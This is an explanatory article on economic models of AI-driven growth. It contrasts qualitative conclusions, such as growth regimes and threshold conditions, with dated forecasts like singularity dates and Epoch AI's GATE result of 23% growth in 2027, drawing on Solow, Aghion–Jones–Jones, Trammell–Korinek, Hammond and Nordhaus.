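# Growth regimes and dated forecasts in economic models of AI: which outputs to trust, and for what

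## What a growth model can tell you: directions, conditions and dates

Economic models of AI-driven growth extend ordinary growth theory, which studies why countries get richer over decades, to work out what happens to output, wages and research when machines take over work that people do now. Their starting point is that output per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. In some models, AI barely changes that rate. In others, growth in world output passes 30% a year, Coefficient Giving's threshold for "explosive growth", and in a few, output becomes infinite on a particular date.

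Growth models of AI can give qualitative results, such as that growth rises rather than falls, or that it keeps accelerating if some condition holds. They can also give numerical forecasts tied to a particular year. The same equations can produce both, but modelers often endorse only the qualitative results.

### Labor, capital, tasks and ideas

A growth model gives output as a function of labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and ideas, and gives the rate at which each of these changes. Most later models build on the one in Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. In that model, people save a fixed share s of output Y and turn it into new capital K, so dK/dt = sY, while the workforce grows at a fixed rate n. When workers have few machines, each extra machine adds a lot of output, and capital grows faster than the workforce. As machines accumulate,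 each one adds less, until capital, workers and output all grow at rate n.

Solow found this by assuming only that the gain from extra machines shrinks far enough, without an exact formula for production. If the gain shrinks too little, capital per worker rises without limit, a case Solow also drew. Economists call these types of long-run behavior growth regimes. Much of the argument about AI is over which regime holds once machines can do nearly everything workers do.

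Economists model automation by splitting production into tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives farming as an example: people with hoes gave way to horses with plows, then to tractors, then to machines steered by GPS. At each step capital replaced labor in a task. How much this adds to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task or input can stand in for another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. σ is zero for left and right shoes, an example from *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), and high for handmade and factory-made goods.

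The gain from improving one task depends heavily on σ. If machines do one of two equally weighted tasks 100 times better and the other is unchanged, total output rises about 30-fold with σ = 2, 10-fold with σ = 1, and just under 2-fold with σ = 0.5. In the last case, no further improvement in the first task can take output past double. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the slow ones, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks, hold back the total. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

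Ideas need an equation of their own. The standard one, due to the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β captures the way ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate, from what they describe as the most extensive study of the question, that amounts to β = 3.1. If λ = 1, the number of researchers then has to grow by 3.1% a year just to keep technology improving at 1% a year. The usual yardstick for an economy's technology is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain.

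The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same definition. The figures above give an r of about 0.32. With human researchers, growth can be steady even when r is well below 1, so long as their number keeps rising. AI changes this because better technology can itself supply more researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers the case where AI does all the research, so that effective research labor R is computing power C times the efficiency A with which AI uses it. Putting R = C·A into the equation and holding C fixed turns the exponent on A into 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 1.

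### One equation and its dates

Without its labels, the result is a very short model. Let y be output, in units that make today's level 1, and let

dy/dt = g0·y^(1+ε).

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of g0·y^ε, where g0 is today's growth rate and ε is the strength of the feedback from the level of output to its own growth (in the research example, ε = λ − β). The growth regime depends only on the sign of ε. If ε is zero, growth stays at g0 forever. If ε is negative, output keeps rising, but its growth slows. If ε is positive, growth keeps accelerating.

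Integrating the equation gives y^(−ε) = 1 − ε·g0·t. If ε is positive, the right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(ε·g0), when output becomes infinite. This is the singularity date, and growth that leads to one is called hyperbolic. Calculating the date requires the size of ε and the starting growth rate g0, as well as the sign of ε.

| ε | Starting growth g0 | Singularity after | Growth passes 30% a year after | Output by then (today = 1) |
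|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2% | never | never | – |
| 0 | 2% | never | never | – |
| 0.1 | 2% | 500 years | 467 years | 577 billion |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100 years | 93 years | 225 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 50 years | 17 years | 58 |

The economy in the third row is in the hyperbolic regime from the first day, but its growth is not explosive for centuries. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% after 100 years and to 4% after 250. It passes 30% only in year 467, when output has multiplied 577 billion times, and some limit on land or energy would presumably have stopped the process long before then. Evidence that growth is hyperbolic is therefore not by itself evidence that explosive growth is near. The last row has the same ε and differs only in its starting growth rate, which is enough to bring explosive growth forward by 450 years.

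A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that the work under discussion used "hyperbolic" sometimes to mean ε = 1 exactly and sometimes any ε above zero. The wider meaning is the one that matters for the regime. Ord points out that if technology follows dA/dt = A·log A instead of a power law, growth outpaces every exponential, yet A stays finite at every date. Whether accelerating growth has a singularity date therefore depends on the form of the equation, which modelers tend to choose for convenience.

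Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity would really occur. Physicists often read a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point, and Ord suggests reading growth models the same way. Solow made a similar point decades earlier. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he applied this equation to capital, with a saving rate of 10% and ε = 0.05, and found that a country like Germany or France would reach infinite output in about 200 years. "They should live so long," he remarked. He warned against taking such calculations literally and used this one to show how fragile the model was.

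### Five kinds of output

The same small equation can yield five different things, and they differ in how much a modeler must know to get them.

The least demanding output is the direction of an effect. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of the survey, finds that automating production raises growth and lowers labor's share of income under almost any standard assumptions. The direction can also be undetermined, as it is there for wages.

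A comparative static describes how a result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed. In the toy equation, doubling g0 halves the time to the singularity for any positive ε. In Solow's model, a country that saves more ends up with permanently higher output but only temporarily faster growth.

A threshold condition is an inequality in the parameters, here ε > 0, that decides the growth regime. To use it, one has to know whether ε is above zero in the real world. How far above zero it is affects only the timing.

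A simulated path shows one row of the table year by year. It needs a value for every parameter and for the starting point, which modelers choose to match data or earlier estimates, a step called calibration. The result is a forecast conditional on those values.

Without the "if", the same figure becomes an unconditional point forecast, such as a growth rate for 2030. The mathematics is the same, but the forecaster also believes that the values are right, that the equation omits nothing important, and that it will keep applying until that date. A reader who sees the number in a headline usually cannot tell whether anyone believes these things.

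One such date passed three weeks ago. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the toy equation to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. Their exponent corresponds to an ε of about 1.01, and their singularity date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The margin of error came from the fit to past data, so it did not account for the chance that the equation would stop applying.

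The growth regime behind the fitted curve stopped applying almost at once. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article presenting the curve came out. By the fitted curve, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's projections nevertheless stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Population changes slowly after its growth rate turns, so a curve can match the head count for decades after the regime behind it has ended. Here the growth rate began to fall while population was still rising, which implies a negative ε, although two thousand years of earlier data had pointed to a positive one.

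Cohen's diagnosis is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation has no term for that choice, but the criticism is a little unfair to von Foerster and his coauthors, who ended by calling for a mechanism to hold population constant. They estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to Shendruk, the birth rate today is roughly half the 1960 rate.

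Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, revived the equation with better statistics, fitting a version with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He estimated ε at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), the median year of explosion at 2047, and the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69. The last figure assumes the model is right, so it may be little reason for confidence that output will explode. Roodman does not make that assumption. He offers a directional reading, in which output will not become infinite but may still increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI. In another reading, output collapses if growth undermines some essential resource. Under both readings, the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

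### When the sign is as uncertain as the date

The sign of ε seems a safer output than the date because it needs less information, but that advantage shrinks as ε approaches zero. Suppose a careful study estimates ε at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, and growth starts at 2%. The central estimate gives a singularity in 2,500 years. The 95% confidence interval for ε runs from about −0.08 to 0.12, which includes both a singularity in about 420 years and growth that fades without producing one. The study therefore leaves the regime at least as uncertain as the date.

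More ordinary data does not help much. Over a century, an economy that starts at 2% growth ends at 2.5% if ε is 0.1 and at 1.7% if ε is −0.1, and a single recession moves annual growth by more than either change. Solow made the same point about his own ε of 0.05, at which 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output. He thought so small a departure from zero might be empirically undetectable, although output becomes infinite within two centuries if ε is 0.05 and never does if ε is zero.

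Estimates for AI research seem to fall in this awkward region. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judges the evidence inconclusive on whether returns to software research are high enough for hyperbolic growth, and advises preparing for the possibility. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure directly how much AI research productivity rises when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power only if the rise is at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, below that threshold. But they find that the figure has been increasing recently, and they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. The 15% also depends on the calibration, so a calibration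 error could move the threshold as well as the estimate.

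## Conditions without dates: Aghion, Jones and Jones, Trammell and Korinek, and Nordhaus's tests

Modelers can avoid this measurement problem by stating the condition for each growth regime and leaving open whether the world meets it. Aghion, Jones and Jones did this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. One of the Joneses is Charles Jones, who is behind the ideas equation above. They wrote mainly to shape a research agenda, and they attached no year or probability to any of their cases.

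### Automating some tasks or all of them

In their model, output comes from a large number of equally weighted tasks. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Firms spread capital K evenly over the automated tasks and workers L evenly over the others. The result depends on σ, and for σ = 0.5 the formula is short:

Y = A / [b²/K + (1−b)²/L].

If b stays fixed while capital accumulates, the term b²/K shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling of A·L/(1−b)². The ceiling is 4AL if machines do half of the tasks, 100AL if they do 90%, and 10,000AL if they do 99%. Automating more tasks can therefore raise output greatly, but the gain comes only once. As output nears the ceiling, it again grows only as fast as A·L. The same holds for other values of σ below 1, with the exponent 2 replaced by 1/(1−σ).

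Growth can continue if b keeps rising. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. Then (1−b)² falls by about 2% a year, and output eventually grows at 2% a year without any other technical progress, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. When Aghion and colleagues simulate a path of this kind, machines end up doing nearly all tasks, yet capital's share of income levels off at around a third and workers receive the rest. This happens because automated goods become so cheap that they take up a limited part of spending, however many of them there are.

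This looks a lot like the twentieth century, with its steady growth and stable income shares. But the result holds only if automation is the sole form of technical progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, so that A rises too, growth is generally not steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones also simulated 30-year spells of automation alternating with 30-year pauses, and got a period of slow growth and high capital income somewhat like recent American experience. They add that other parameter values would produce a wide range of paths, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the simulation.

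With σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, so partial automation raises growth permanently. With g at 1%, long-run growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths. The economist Joseph Zeira proposed a model of this type in 1998. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen throughout the past two centuries or more of automation, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. Aghion and colleagues respond by assuming a σ below 1. With σ above 1, workers are dispensable, and capital can drive growth by itself even if no more tasks are automated.

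Once machines do every task in production, σ no longer matters, because no human task is left to hold back output. Output is Y = A·K and grows at rate g + s·A, minus depreciation. As A improves, this rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion and hyperbolic growth Type II. Writers who predict "the singularity" often don't say which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to around 2045, as expecting Type I, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge as expecting Type II.

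A Type I explosion can happen at almost any time. Suppose a unit of capital initially yields a third of a unit of output a year, people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and A grows by 1% a year. Growth then starts at 4.3% and takes about 140 years to pass 30%. If a unit of capital initially yields three units instead, the economy is in the same regime, but growth starts at 71%.

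If production still needs workers, so that output is A·L, but machines do all the research, capital takes the place of researchers in the ideas equation. Capital grows in line with output, and therefore with A, so growth is hyperbolic if r exceeds 1, as in Ord's case of software that improves itself.

Partial automation can also be enough for a singularity if σ = 1. Give capital an exponent of α in production and ξ in research. Capital then grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), and growth is hyperbolic if

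ξ/(1−α) > β.

If β is 0.5, for example, machines that do half of the tasks in each sector are sufficient.

| Tasks that machines do | σ below 1 | σ equal to 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of production | One-time gain in output | Permanently faster growth | Capital drives growth, which accelerates as machines improve |
| All of production | Growth accelerates as machines improve | Same | Same |
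| A fixed share of research | One-time gain in technology | Permanently faster growth, hyperbolic above a threshold | As if machines did all research |
| All of research | Hyperbolic if r exceeds 1 | Same | Same |
| All of both | Hyperbolic however quickly ideas get harder to find | Same | Same |

The proof of the threshold for partial automation contained a mistake. In margin notes on the chapter, Charles Jones records that Philip Trammell found the wrong step and supplied a correct proof, and that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, later produced an elegant one. The threshold itself did not change. Readers can check a claim of this kind by working through the algebra, but algebra can't confirm a forecast of the growth rate in 2030.

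The algebra cannot establish whether the equations fit the economy, and Aghion and colleagues list several ways they might not. Ideas may run out for machines as well as for people. In their image, AI might be a better fisherman, but it fishes in the same pond. Some essential tasks may improve slowly even when machines do them. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits power plants. And if an intelligence explosion makes all thinking free but physical tasks remain essential, the direct effect on output may be modest unless the AI also finds ways to speed up the physical work.

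One objection is that faster machines could lower growth. Suppose each innovation takes two steps, and only people can do the second. If machines speed up the first step, rivals' inventions replace each new product sooner, so inventors earn less from it. In the limit, nobody pays for human research, and growth falls to zero. If machines can do the second step too, growth becomes explosive again.

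### Results that hold across models

In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek put this model and many others into a common framework. They say they do not assess the probability of particular scenarios. In the 2023 version, they referred readers who wanted a probability to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of at least a tenfold rise in the growth rate at about 50% if machines can match skilled people at all cognitive tasks this century.

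Their most robust finding is that if machines can replace workers throughout production, growth accelerates and labor's share of income falls toward zero. The simplest case is Y = A·K + B·L, where B is the productivity of workers. Output can be turned into more machines but not into more people, so machines multiply and labor's share, B·L/(A·K + B·L), shrinks. They find that lower saving does not prevent this, because under standard preferences the saving rate cannot fall fast enough. Scarce land and minerals slow the process without stopping it. If natural resources keep their present share of income, which is below 5%, and σ between them and everything else is 1, growth settles at a steady rate more than ten times the old one. An economy that grows at 2% today would end up at about 27%.

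There are exceptions. Labor's share stays constant in a special case where machines can build machines unaided, consumer goods still need workers, and σ is exactly 1. Trammell (2025) also points out, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, that measured growth can fail to follow productive capacity, so a forecaster could be right about capacity and wrong about GDP. Statisticians compute GDP growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. If people spend 2% of their income on goods whose quantity doubles every year and 98% on goods that grow by 1%, measured growth is about 3%.

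Automating research alone is one of the ambiguous cases. With r at about a third and a constant population, it does not sustain even steady growth. With a growing population, it raises long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But research effort could jump long before growth settles at this slow long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

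The value of r could also differ for machines. One large, well-integrated AI system may get more out of extra resources than many separate human brains do, and a lab can copy its best model instead of hiring progressively weaker researchers. Measured returns in computer hardware and software are also higher than in the economy as a whole. But some experiments have to happen one after another, and research may need data that only a growing economy generates. Trammell and Korinek do not say which effects are larger.

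Wages are ambiguous for a different reason. Total output explodes while labor's share of it collapses, and the product of the two can rise or fall. In a model where capital can be either equipment for workers or robots that work alone, owners shift capital out of equipment as robots improve, and workers lose the machines that made them productive. If capital's exponent in the sector that employs people is a third, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as that of the robots. Calibration does not help much. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calibrated a task model to macroeconomic data and found that wages rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. The survey shows that the same data fit another version of the model, in which the wage after full automation is different.

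The two versions of the survey differ on these results. In the October 2023 abstract, automation of production "typically" speeds up growth, and automated research speeds it further. In the September 2025 version, full automation of production "robustly" raises growth, but automated research "may not produce it in isolation". Trammell and Korinek became more confident about production and less confident about research, while AI was improving mostly at tasks that researchers do.

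They do make one forecast, though without a date. If a machine that does all human work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if machines never get cheaper. They argue that rapid growth with a falling labor share will therefore likely come at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it. This forecast is compatible with a wait of five years or five hundred, and growth theory can't go much further without numbers.

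### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond doubts that the theory goes even that far. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he responds to two works that put more weight on such models, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving and a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. He calls their explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". If AI workers can do everything, labor drops out of the production function, leaving capital that makes more capital, with an exponent α. As in Solow's calculation, output goes to infinity if α is slightly above 1, while growth fades if it is slightly below. Hammond argues that a model this sensitive to small changes in α is a thought experiment and a poor basis for a forecast.

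He is right that the behavior changes abruptly, but here steady growth is the outcome that requires an exact value, α = 1. The same is true of the condition ξ/(1−α) > β once technology also improves. Trammell and Korinek note that growth is hyperbolic if the left side is larger and exponential only if the two sides are equal. If the right side is larger, growth fades unless population grows.

Hyperbolic growth also occurs over a wide range of values. If machines do all the research, the condition becomes r > 1 − α. With r at 0.32, any α above 0.68 is enough, the figure Hammond quotes from Erdil and Besiroglu. Full automation of production would put α at about 0.95 if natural resources keep a 5% share. Hammond's better argument is about r itself, which he expects to drift toward zero without a major breakthrough. On these numbers, growth would keep accelerating until r fell below 0.05, about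 a sixth of the present estimate, which gives the two sides a threshold to measure r against.

The reply has limits too. Steady growth needs no exact value in models where a growing number of people do the research. The condition above also assumes σ = 1. With σ below 1, growth can accelerate without end only if machines do every essential task, so something like Hammond's knife edge returns, between 99% and 100% automation. In the example with σ = 0.5, an economy stuck at 99% has no singularity, yet its ceiling is 2,500 times higher than that of an economy at 50%, and the climb toward it could include a long period of very fast growth. The regime is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades. The calibrated path matters more, and in the one that Jones and Tonetti compute, weak links make the acceleration "remarkably slow".

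Hammond also objects that increasing returns in one firm or city need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but its customers will eventually want hamburgers. He adds that consumption itself is a bottleneck, since people have 24 hours in a day and can enjoy only so many cars. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would exceed demand and profits would collapse.

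The point about consumption concerns the one exception Trammell and Korinek allow in their argument about saving. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the acceleration if extra consumption lost its value quickly enough as people got richer. They present this as a mathematical possibility, while Hammond thinks it is how people actually are. Nobody has seen how people behave at a hundred times today's income, so there is little evidence. Hammond still agrees with the modelers on the direction. He expects AI to increase growth temporarily, and possibly dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

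### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus took a more empirical approach, working out what national statistics should show if an economy were heading for a singularity and then checking the data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft with American data to about 2015, has one test for consumer demand and six for production. Nordhaus hoped the tests would serve as "a running scoreboard".

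Nordhaus's tests come from a model in which output depends on labor and on "information capital", whose productivity improves rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and because the economy can make more of it, growth accelerates. In one simulation, Nordhaus fixed labor, set σ at 1.25 and let the productivity of capital rise by 10% a year. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his definition of the singularity, around when capital's share of income passed 80%.

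| Expected sign | Data | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods whose prices fall fastest | 89 kinds of consumption, 1929–2012 | Their share fell slightly | Negative |
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Peak in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
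| Rising share of income for capital | 1948–2015 | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, 80% around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Falling slowly overall, modest rises for information capital | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Rising, though computers lost ground recently | Positive, 80% more than a century away |
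| Faster TFP growth outside information technology, hidden by poor statistics | Industry data to 2014 | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), reaches the same conclusion, calls it tentative, and presents the tests as early warning signs. In Trammell and Korinek's summary of the article, capital and labor are still poor substitutes, growth is not rising, information technology is not taking over the capital stock, and other forces easily explain the modest rise in capital's share. They also report that one of them has updated the analysis to 2025, in work not yet published, and that the conclusions did not change. That work also found little sign that machines are building machines at an accelerating pace in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

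The individual tests deserve different amounts of trust. The test for σ is central to the model, but an estimate near 1 cannot show which regime holds, just as an estimate of ε near zero could not. Nordhaus admits that on σ the data "speak softly if at all". The productivity test is the clearest, and it was plainly negative. A positive result would have been harder to interpret, as he notes, because productivity growth can rise for reasons unrelated to machines replacing people.

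Nordhaus's test based on capital's share of income depends heavily on his model. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines gradually take over nearly every task, and capital's share climbs for decades while growth stays moderate, so the test would raise a false alarm. In another, they choose the pace of automation so that capital's share stays constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout, and the test would miss it. Their industry data also suggest that the share is a poor gauge of automation. Carmakers bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, but across industries, the adoption of robots had little correlation with the change in capital's share from 2004 to 2014. Market power and the decline of unions also affect the share.

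Nordhaus also derived dates from these tests by extending the trends in the two positive ones until they reached 80%. Those dates are conditional forecasts that assume the trends stay linear, whereas the hypothesis under test is that they will bend. His date of around 2100 therefore shows that the trend before 2015 was slow. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if AI makes capital a better substitute for labor than it was then.

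The warning the tests could give depends on where the acceleration starts. In Nordhaus's simulation, machines gradually displace workers in production, and capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off. Trammell and Korinek point out that an acceleration starting in AI research would look different. Research is a small part of the economy, and the change could be nearly discontinuous, with little sign in ordinary economic statistics beforehand. Interest rates and investment might move earlier, since they respond to expected growth. Negative results in 2025 for output, productivity and capital's share are good evidence that production had not yet entered an accelerating regime, but weak evidence about how AI research will affect production in the following few years.

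## Epoch AI's GATE model: a 2027 growth figure its authors do not believe

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that puts numbers on a theory of this kind. Most of the attention went to its result that, with the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Ege Erdil started the project and developed much of the theory. He and Tamay Besiroglu also wrote the earlier paper that Hammond attacked. Two of Erdil's coauthors on GATE have since called the 23% figure extremely unlikely, but they defend more general conclusions from the same simulations.

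### From investment to output and back

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) links AI and the economy in a loop. Investment buys compute, compute lets AI do more tasks, the extra work raises output, and part of that output pays for more investment. The simulation starts in 2025 and runs in one-year steps.

The investment can go into chips and data centers, or into research on better chips or better algorithms. All of it adds to "effective compute", a count of computing operations that gives more weight to those run with better algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result, every existing chip counts double, whereas a better chip design improves only chips bought afterwards. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year. Expanding quickly is expensive, since a chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings, adding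 as many chips in one year as the world already has costs ten times as much per chip as a small purchase.

Part of the effective compute trains AI systems, and the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and all of them once a training run reaches about 10^36.5 operations, almost eleven orders of magnitude above the largest run at the start of 2025. Each of roughly the last six tenfold increases adds about 15% of all tasks. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", which replace people one for one in any task AI can do. A digital worker for the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as one for the easiest.

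Output then follows from Y = A·T^0.65·K^0.35, where T combines all the tasks that people and digital workers do. Each year an imaginary planner, who knows how everything will turn out, divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

GATE holds the technology level A fixed, so AI improves chips and algorithms but no other technology. This is a large omission, since the automation of research produced the hyperbolic cases in Aghion, Jones and Jones. Erdil and colleagues left it out partly because it would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, and a planner can't easily compare futures in which consumption is unlimited. GATE also caps the efficiency of chips and algorithms and the heat that computers can give off, and although its growth can be explosive, it has no singularity date.

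### How far bottlenecks hold back output

GATE adds up the tasks with the formula

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where T_i is the amount of work done on task i. The substitution parameter ρ is another way of writing σ, since ρ = (σ−1)/σ. The default, −0.65, corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, so the tasks that only people can do are weak links. Suppose AI did its share of the tasks in unlimited amounts while the stock of ordinary capital stayed the same. Output could then rise only to the following multiples of its level without AI.

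| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, displaced workers move to other tasks | ρ = −0.65, displaced workers stop working | ρ = −5, displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 |

The first column uses GATE's default, and −5 is the strongest bottleneck that Epoch's online version of the model allows. Capital would also grow, which would raise all of these ceilings.

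How fast output grows toward such a ceiling depends on how fast automation happens. If AI takes over 30% of tasks and output rises 1.8-fold within four years, growth averages 16% a year. If the same change takes twenty years, growth averages 3%, about normal for the world economy. In GATE, the speed of automation depends on how much the planner invests.

The value of −0.65 is also weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues took a range of estimates for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from a review of earlier studies, converted both ends to ρ and chose a value near the midpoint. Those studies measured how easily capital replaces labor in the American economy, but GATE uses the value to represent how easily one kind of work, such as driving, replaces another, such as nursing.

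### The simulated numbers

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth exceeds 30% only once AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They had expected explosive growth because AI workers in the model multiply much faster than people do. They were surprised that it came so long before full automation, and that growth usually still accelerated greatly within the first five years when bottlenecks were much stronger than the default.

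In 2025, the planner's best choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24% of world output. Erdil and colleagues had estimated actual spending on compute at around $200 billion a year. To estimate the capital stock, they assume the world saves about 27% of its output, so the planner's investment would take nearly all of the world's savings. Potlogea and Ho explain the sum by the potential gain from full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation. Ignoring discounting, getting a gain of $50 trillion a year six months earlier is worth $25 trillion.

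Potlogea and Ho then switched on three optional additions to the model that should slow growth. The first, the "R&D wedge", makes the planner underestimate the returns to research tenfold, to imitate companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The third assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

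With all three additions on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which matches the fastest growth East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two additions together reduce the initial investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. The R&D wedge alone barely changes it.

These additions are weaker tests than they seem. In the uncertain scenario, the planner fears that AI will get stuck, but Erdil and colleagues built the model so that AI always reaches full automation and the planner eventually learns this. The R&D wedge applies to research on chips and algorithms but not to training runs, although competitors may also capture much of a trained model's value. The wedge's small effect therefore doesn't show that weak incentives matter little.

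### What Epoch disowns and what it keeps

In the post that launched *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. It reported that growth during automation ran at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. The low end, about 6% a year, is comparable to a good decade for China, while the high end, about 60%, has no precedent for the world economy. Epoch AI also called the investment figure, then 20% of world output, unrealistic. In the model's documentation, it describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. It adds that the solution procedure can make errors, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

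The 23% figure is a conditional forecast, and Epoch doubts the conditions. Potlogea and Ho call the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible". They keep two qualitative conclusions: that AI could greatly accelerate growth under a wider range of assumptions than they used to think, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. They note that the second has to be weighed against the harm AI development could do.

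They also argue for a narrower claim than the simulations might suggest. They disagree with anyone who puts the chance that growth above 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%. Their argument doesn't count against someone who thinks the chance is 10%. They write that their simulations show a significant acceleration "more often than not", but that frequency is not a probability, because it depends on which settings the modelers chose to run.

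Erdil's own forecast shows how far a modeler's beliefs can be from a model's default run. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, the year of the 23% growth figure, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. These would be striking advances, but far short of AI doing a third of the world's work.

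Erdil disagrees with GATE mainly about the early years, when the default run already has growth of over 20%. He disagrees much less about the end point. The Epoch team's launch post has the world building enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades, which fits a median of 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, mainly through AI that speeds up AI research without needing more chips. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over three years, which Patel rounds to about 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029. GATE can't be used to judge these odds, because it allows large software gains in a single year only if the entire economy grows at absurd rates, above 1,000% a year.

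### Two reviews

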